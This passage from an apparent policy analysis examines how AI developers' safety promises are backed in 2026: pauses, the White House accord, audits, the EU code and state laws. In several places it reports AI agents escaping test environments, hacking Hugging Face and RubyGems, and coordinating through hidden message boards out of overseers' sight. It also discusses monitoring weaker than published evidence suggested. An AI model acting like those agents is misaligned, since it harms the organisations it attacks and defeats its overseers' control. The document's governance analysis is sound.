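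Each developer would need to know that the others had stopped. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside every company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. No company would then have to show its secrets to a rival's engineers, which was the problem that worried the oil spill commission. The evaluators would also have to report breaches quickly, since promises in the repeated game soon fail when cheating stays hidden. OpenAI's September pause began on the 20th, but the public did not hear about it until the 25th.

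Evaluators would also need a precise definition of a pause. A company that had agreed to stop only pretraining could use its chips for reinforcement learning and still improve its models. Even well-placed insiders can miss what happens during training. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, which the company discovered only after the attack on Hugging Face.

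American antitrust law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products is close to the classic example of one. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and said the argument belonged in Congress. Informal encouragement from officials would not protect developers either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had tacitly approved their scheme.

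The law still gives developers some options. Each may pause on its own, and they may lobby together for a law that slows all of them. Courts also judge shared technical standards more leniently than agreements about when to release a product. Congress could exempt a joint pause from antitrust law. The President might also be able to use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary, government-sponsored agreement for national defence. Federal officials used the Act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

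Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. Developers can therefore arrange the least effective kind of slowdown themselves, but they need the government's help with the most effective kind. Even with that help, an American pause could not last much longer than the American lead over China unless Chinese developers joined it. Amodei puts that lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases.

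By November, Amodei was proposing federal legislation that would include limits on the pace of development. This partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for rules to solve the problem it described.

### What an outside reviewer could see

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

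METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

In November METR used internal data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress,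 though it attributed this to what it expected from future models.

The timing suggests that the review may have influenced Anthropic, but the company might have reached the same conclusion anyway. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions seriously limit the public review, because a competitor deciding whether to slow down would want to see exactly this evidence.

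These reviews are better than the self-assessments that most developers publish, because METR could see confidential material and was willing to criticise the company in public. But METR could not order a delay and, unlike INPO, had no regulator to turn to. It could only publish its opinion, with some of the evidence removed.

### Staff who raise concerns

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer's own researchers can sometimes hold back a product. A dispute at OpenAI soon afterwards raised doubts about how freely they can speak to outsiders. On 9 October the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

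The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

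Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A developer has legitimate secrets, and some, such as security weaknesses, would be dangerous to reveal. Yet an evaluator depends on staff to explain what the documents leave out. If employees believe a frank conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, they may say less, even if OpenAI had good reason for these dismissals. Evaluators inside the company would therefore need written rules on what staff may tell them, preferably ones the developer cannot change alone.

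### The price of withdrawing a promise

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported the charge that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

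The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. They judged the company against its own warnings more than against its competitors. Anthropic had still ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

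Withdrawing its promise did Anthropic some harm, since critics were still citing the decision nine months later, when the company most wanted investors' confidence. Anthropic announced its training delay 12 days after the statement. Amodei said the company had acted to hold itself to a higher standard, and there is no public evidence that the criticism changed its plans.

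## What does the White House accord of 2026 require, and what backs it?

On 29 September 2026, two months before Anthropic announced its delay, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic and five other companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a new promise by the companies to the government. The accord is a current test of the shadow of hierarchy, the threat of state action behind a voluntary arrangement. The US government had shown that summer that it could force a model off the market, but on the day of the signing the president and the Speaker of the House promised not to restrict the industry.

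### The months before the signing

At the start of June, the White House issued an executive order on voluntary testing of new models before release. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the next day. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also had a bipartisan draft bill at the time, so a federal law seemed at least possible.

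Less than two weeks after the order, officials turned to compulsion. The export-control action of 12 June led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw Fable 5, one of its newest models. Officials used existing powers, so they did not need a vote in Congress. Losing a flagship product, even briefly, is a much heavier burden than anything the companies later accepted in the accord.

Incidents involving the developers' own models then gave officials more to worry about. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for much of the AI industry, and Duball credits that breach with setting off the latest push for safety rules. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta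 had also disclosed an incident.

OpenAI faced the most pressure. Plaintiffs in a class action in a California court accused it of breaking the state's computer-crime law, and argued that it was no defense that the agents had acted on their own. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the breach. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing of models.

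### Who wrote it and who signed

The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. He had sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president about a week earlier. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg then discussed some principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the executives had lunch at the White House. Huang gathered support for it, and he and administration officials helped shape the text.

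A company wrote the first draft of the rule, after talking to the politician with the most say over whether the House votes on a law. That looks like an attempt to forestall legislation, though a company that sincerely wanted common rules might have done the same. The draft also had to suit developers as different as Anthropic, which had come first in the Future of Life Institute's grades that July, and xAI, which had failed. A text that both would sign within days was unlikely to demand much that xAI strongly disliked.

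Trump signed the accord alongside Huang, Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, so later reports list SpaceX instead, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) explain in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Both companies had signed the White House pledge of 2023, and both build models and rent computers to other developers. They can benefit from any public trust the accord creates without hiring an auditor. Nvidia's signature has limited value because the accord covers how a company controls its own models. Nvidia did not promise to withhold chips from developers that break their commitments, the one penalty it is unusually well placed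 to impose.

### Four layers of control

The text fits on one page, plus a page of signatures, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly all of it. Each company promises to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must also keep models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
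2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense, but said they would carry them out whether or not the law required it.

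The new accord improves on the 2023 pledge by covering training as well. The pledge dealt mainly with testing models for release, and several of the summer's incidents happened while companies were still testing their models. The fourth layer is also new. A director who has received a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident, so the board has a reason to take the warning seriously.

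In another respect, the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, because none of its four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. A company must fix "issues", but it decides what counts as an issue and when one is fixed. It could comply with all four layers and still release a model that its own auditor considered dangerous.

### What "morally binding" means

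Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that never hires an auditor would break its word to the president, the other signatories and the public, but no court could order it to comply. The accord contains no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it.

The president also described the accord as "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The comparison overstates the accord's force, since judges can enforce a constitution against the people who signed it. When reporters asked about harmful uses of AI, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would catch those responsible. Those agencies might pursue a criminal who misuses a model, but that is separate from whether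 a developer keeps its promise to have its controls audited.

The accord has limited oversight. Trump said at the signing that he would soon name someone to oversee it and that he was considering a board of about ten people to watch over the industry. By December the administration had an AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force can summon the companies to a meeting and ask what they have done, which was nobody's job after 2023. But the accord gives it no power to punish a company whose answer is unsatisfactory.

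### The deadlines agreed in December

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the task force met all six companies, and the White House published a timetable that evening. The table follows the summary in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and adds the evidence an outsider would need to tell whether a company had complied.

| Deadline | What each company will do | What would show that it had |
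|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Names, staff numbers and powers, which it need not publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms of engagement |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company releases them |
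| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord | A statement from the board |

Dates make a promise easier to check, and these could prompt companies to act sooner, as the Seoul deadline seems to have done. The dates came nine weeks after the signing, which is quick for a document with no legal force.

The commitment on the board committee is worded more softly than the one on the auditor. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tries and fails to arrange a meeting will still have kept its commitment.

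The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor could start work without settled standards to audit against. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The board committee could meet at the end of January, review standards the company had just adopted, and report full compliance before the auditor had examined anything.

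### What the auditor will be checking

Much depends on the third layer, the audit, because the other three leave the company to check itself. The audit's main weakness is that the company sets the standard. According to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the intentions are the company's own.

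Suppose a developer designs a system to alert staff within 24 hours if an agent contacts an outside website without permission. The auditor finds that the alerts arrive in 20 hours and passes the system. The system works as designed and the audit is accurate, but the 24-hour target is inadequate because an agent could do a great deal of damage in that time. Responsible Care had the same problem, since its auditors certified management systems and not emissions.

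The minimum standards due in January could help if they were demanding and the same for all six companies. But the White House statement describes them as internal standards and does not make clear whether the companies will share one set or each write its own.

The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The September text has companies "partner with" an auditor, and the December statement has them "hire" one. Neither document prevents a company from replacing an auditor after a critical report. An auditor that expects to earn a fee every year has a reason to avoid offending its client, even if it never writes anything false.

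Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, so payment alone does not make an audit worthless. But American law gives financial audits protections that the accord lacks. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors must appoint the auditor. The auditor follows standards that neither it nor its client wrote, and investors can read its opinion. Under the accord, managers may choose the auditor and help define the standard, and the auditor's findings go to the board.

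Nothing requires the company to publish those findings. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the public may learn only that an audit took place. An inspection scheme can still work when its results are secret. INPO did not publish its grades, but the nuclear industry's insurer and rival chief executives saw them. The accord gives no outsider a comparable right to see an AI auditor's report.

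Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations published conditions for a credible review in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They were responding to a call from the heads of several leading developers for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The paper's signatories accepted that a developer might pay its evaluator if the payment did not depend on the findings. They also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, to have no other significant business with the developer, and to be open about their methods, findings and access. They recommended several evaluators for each company, with any disagreements made public.

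The accord's only condition for auditors is that they be "independent", which it does not define. An accounting firm that also earned millions in consulting fees from a developer would fail the Forum's test but might pass the accord's. The accord also treats "auditor" and "evaluator" as interchangeable, though their work can differ. An accountant might confirm that a monitoring system exists and that staff read its alerts, while a technical evaluator such as METR could try to get a model to evade the system.

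Firms that sell audits are among the accord's critics, and some people who want stricter rules for evaluators are evaluators themselves. They would gain business or influence from a tougher clause, so their opinion of how much auditing the industry needs should carry somewhat less weight. But anyone can check their objections to the wording against the clause itself, which leaves the standard to the company.

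### A start, or a substitute?

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in making their models safer.

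There is a reasonable case for the accord. The companies went from an idea at a dinner to a signed text in about a week, while Congress has failed for years to agree on anything comparable. The accord also includes developers with poor records. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero for internal audit, so some developers, by promising to create an internal team and hire an outside auditor, have committed to more than they had put in writing before.

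Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when doing so is expensive. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. On this view, the accord does not change developers' incentives to release models early.

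The accord governs a company only if it makes the company do something it would otherwise have avoided. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. Anthropic had already let METR examine confidential material, so hiring an auditor might change little there. The accord will have done more if xAI or Meta gives an outsider similar access for the first time. Even then, the company might only be starting early on the independent audits that an Illinois law will require of large developers from 2028.

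### How serious is the threat of a law?

According to the usual theory, companies make burdensome promises only if they fear something worse. They had little to fear from Congress in September. Trump said on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, and Johnson promised no legislation. Johnson also said that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus had been hard to reach. In the Senate, opponents had blocked a bill to make safety reviews mandatory.

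The European plastics and paper companies signed their agreements under a threat that later faded. With the White House accord, the government gave up much of its threat just as the AI companies signed. That leaves officials little to bargain with if a company misses a deadline, unless they are willing to reverse themselves.

Political donations may also have weakened the threat. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president, and other AI executives and investors were among its largest donors. Trump also opposes restrictions because he sees AI as a winner-take-all race with China, so the donations do not prove that the companies bought the policy.

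The public is more worried than the president. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken about ten days before the signing, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Some legislators want to go much further than mandatory audits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

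A ban can influence a company even if it is unlikely to pass, because it would cost the company so much. Suppose an ordinary safety law would cost a developer 100 and has a 5% chance of passing, while a ban would cost it 1,000 and has a 1% chance. The expected cost is 5 for the law and 10 for the ban, so the ban is the larger threat even though it is less likely.

But a developer will pay only for the risk that the accord removes. In Segerson and Miceli's bargain, signing an agreement prevents the law altogether, which the accord did not do. If the accord cut the chance of the safety law to 0.03 and the chance of the ban to 0.008, each cut would lower the developer's expected cost by 2, so it would accept a voluntary cost of at most 4. An audit with no fixed standard and no published result may well cost less than that.

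For the same reason, a company may be tempted to neglect the promise later. One company's poor audit will hardly change the chance of a law if the other five look respectable, unless the failure becomes a scandal. The threat of a law is also weaker for companies that want one. OpenAI had published its own federal blueprint, and Amodei had proposed legislation by November. Both companies might fear a badly written law or a ban, but would have less reason to fear a law that placed the same duties on their rivals.

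### What officials can do without a new law

The withdrawal of Fable 5 is the best evidence that the government can impose a heavy burden on a developer without Congress. Developers may therefore want to stay on good terms with officials, whatever the accord requires. Börzel's theory allows for this because it requires that the state be able to impose a decision, but not that it do so by statute.

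But officials may use this power for reasons unrelated to the accord. Suppose a developer faces a 0.1 chance of an export control that would cost it 200, for an expected cost of 20. If keeping its promises made officials more lenient and cut the chance to 0.08, the expected cost would fall to 16, so compliance would be worth 4. If officials looked only at how dangerous a model is, compliance would be worth nothing in itself. The developer would still have a reason to prevent its models from hacking other companies, because another breach might bring new controls, but it would have no such reason to make its board committee meet on time.

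The government's handling of cryptography research is another example of its informal power. OpenAI and Anthropic used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital messages and payments secure, and told the government. In early December the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays the New York Times' account.

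The two companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) on 5 December. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The statement does not show how far the request changed their behaviour, because they may have restricted access before anyone asked and may have agreed to more in private.

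The request was separate from the accord, but the same people handled both. The NSA is one of the intelligence agencies that Clayton oversees, and his task force discussed cryptography with the companies at the 3 December meeting on the accord's deadlines. The Jerusalem Post reported that officials and companies afterwards repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That reassurance may have made a pause harder to justify.

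Some experts also thought a pause would be a mistake. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. A developer that kept working might therefore have been acting responsibly.

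The episode is a poor guide to whether the six will meet their deadlines, because pausing a line of research is a much greater burden on a company than hiring an auditor. It is a better guide to how companies respond to demanding requests. In June, officials used a legal power and Anthropic withdrew a product. In December, as far as the public record shows, an intelligence agency asked for a pause and got tighter secrecy instead.

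## Do voluntary rules bind more tightly when a law stands behind them?

Officials who ask a developer for a favour, as the NSA reportedly did over cryptography, have little recourse if the developer does only part of what they asked. But legislators have put laws behind some voluntary rules. They may let companies follow a code as the accepted way of showing that they obey a law, or require each developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it. Even where legislators have done neither, a company that breaks its word may violate a general law, such as the ban on deceiving customers.

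### The disinformation code and Twitter's exit

The European Union put a law behind a code for social media before it did so for AI. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation, promising steps such as closing fake accounts and labelling political advertisements. At first, no law stood behind it. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed the code in 2020, it found that companies had applied it unevenly and that there were no common measures for judging the results. A stronger version in 2022 had 44 commitments and required regular reports, though each company could choose which commitments to accept.

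Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that it could run but could not hide, because the Digital Services Act was about to apply. That law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, including risks to public debate, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, now called X, €120 million under the Act, partly for shortcomings in its advertising archive and in the data it gave researchers, both of which the code also covered. Leaving the code did not free the company from the legal duties that overlapped with it, although the fine came two and a half years later.

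In July 2025 the code gained a formal place under the Act. Companies can now cite it as evidence that they are reducing risks, and the yearly outside audits the Act requires must check whether they keep the commitments they have accepted, which makes those commitments harder to break. Legal backing also gave companies a reason to commit to less. Some months before the change, Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's commitments on fact-checking.

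### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers specific to such models, but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code after hearing from 1,000 interested parties, including developers, academics, campaign groups and member states, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice*. Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and seven colleagues led work on the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers commented on drafts but did not write the text.

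The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text, which is much more specific than the Seoul commitments or the White House accord. A signatory must write a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of confirming the framework. For each of the main dangers, the signatory must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do.

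The company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Otherwise it must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it as necessary, and then reassess it. At least once a year, it must check whether it has followed its framework and record any lapses. It must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safety restrictions, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

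The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it would under a purely voluntary framework. But it has to justify that decision to a regulator who can read the whole document.

### What a company gains by signing

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can rely on the code to show compliance, and the Commission will focus on checking that it follows the code. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may get more requests for information and for access to its models. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

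Suppose following the code costs a developer 30, while refusing costs it 35 (20 to devise another acceptable method and 15 to answer the extra questions). The developer will sign the code because that is cheaper. This incentive lasts as long as the law does. The European plastics and paper companies, by contrast, were trying to avoid a law. Once they had agreed, that law became less likely, so their incentive to comply weakened.

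A company that signs the code may still face penalties, since the code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but it would then have to comply with the Act in another way.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, later listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

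Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

In June 2026, Mistral had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul. It has also signed the code, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework if it has a model that the safety chapter covers. But Mistral does not normally have to publish the whole document, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the code's legal backing has made a difference.

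### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that a company can also be fined for a misleading answer to a request for information. Before issuing an order, the Commission will usually hold a dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can then declare these binding, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty.

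The AI Office has mostly relied on talking to companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice". On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, mainly ones it was not already in informal contact with. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

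The next day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. In October the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. It had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the office had asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment.

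Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. On 6 December it was still assessing the companies' replies. Officials have therefore used the law to get information that the companies had not volunteered, but examples of developers delaying or changing a model because of the code are harder to find.

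The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing, so legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that they might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code is clearer, because it requires signatories to assess risks throughout development. But the Commission can impose fines only for breaches of the Act. If the legal experts are right, Kaplan was partly right about the code's scope, and its rules on unreleased models have much less legal force than its other rules.

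The Act also requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. That can make the duty almost as hard to enforce as a vague promise. OpenAI filed a report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. But a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report when its agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

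The AI Office may also be too small for its job. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its safety unit, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more. The experts who led work on the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. They also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter, and warned that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

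Enforcement also carries political risks. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the non-profit that graded the companies' frameworks, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape what followed for years. A developer deciding how carefully to follow the code will care more about whether the Commission is willing to use its powers than about the maximum fine.

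### State laws that enforce a company's own framework

Some American states have made developers' own frameworks enforceable instead of adopting a common code. California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. For example, the company must describe how it sets danger thresholds and uses outside assessors, but the law does not set the thresholds or require an assessor. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach.

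| Feature | California's SB 53 | What New York and Illinois do differently |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 in both states |
| Threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | New York uses the same revenue figure |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | New York allows 72 hours |
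| Outside audit | Not required | Illinois requires one every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

California's law also covers what a developer does before release. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office an assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. This matters because developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model. The state law is clearer about internal use than the EU's AI Act, which has an exemption for research.

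According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, SB 53 also protects safety staff who report serious dangers, or violations of the law, to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal officials. It does not clearly protect an employee who talks to a private evaluator such as METR, which was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

A large developer violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own framework. Suppose the framework promises two weeks of outside testing for biological-weapons risks before every major release, and the developer skips the tests to catch up with a rival. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the developer also announced that it had followed its framework, the false statement is a second violation, and the maximum rises to $2 million.

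In April the developer rewrites its framework to say that it "may commission outside tests where appropriate". The law allows this as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. In June it releases another model without outside tests and breaks no rule. The state can still punish the developer for what it did in March, but not for abandoning the promise. The fine is also small. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so launching two weeks early could easily be worth more than the fine.

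The same developer would have more trouble under the EU code. A signatory's framework has to remain at least state-of-the-art, so dropping tests that other leading developers still run would be hard to defend. The developer would send the AI Office the new text with an explanation of the change. It could leave the code, but it would still have to show it was managing the risk as the Act requires. If its revenue were $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

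A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that California enforces. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it removed the voluntary policy's promise to pause.

Illinois's audits could make frameworks harder to ignore, since an outsider will check each large developer every year. But if the auditors compare a company's conduct only with its own framework, the developer in the example could pass in June because it changed its framework in April.

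### Customers, investors and victims

General laws can apply to a company's promise even if no AI law mentions it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which include statements likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

Privacy policies are the main precedent. Few American companies had a general legal duty to promise privacy, but the FTC treated a broken privacy promise as deception. Facebook settled such a case in 2012, then agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement. A first offence usually leads to an order about future conduct rather than a fine, so the largest penalties fall on companies that violate an earlier order.

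*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported an FTC investigation of the two companies on 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord. Two weeks later the FTC sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages. The agency sought information about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

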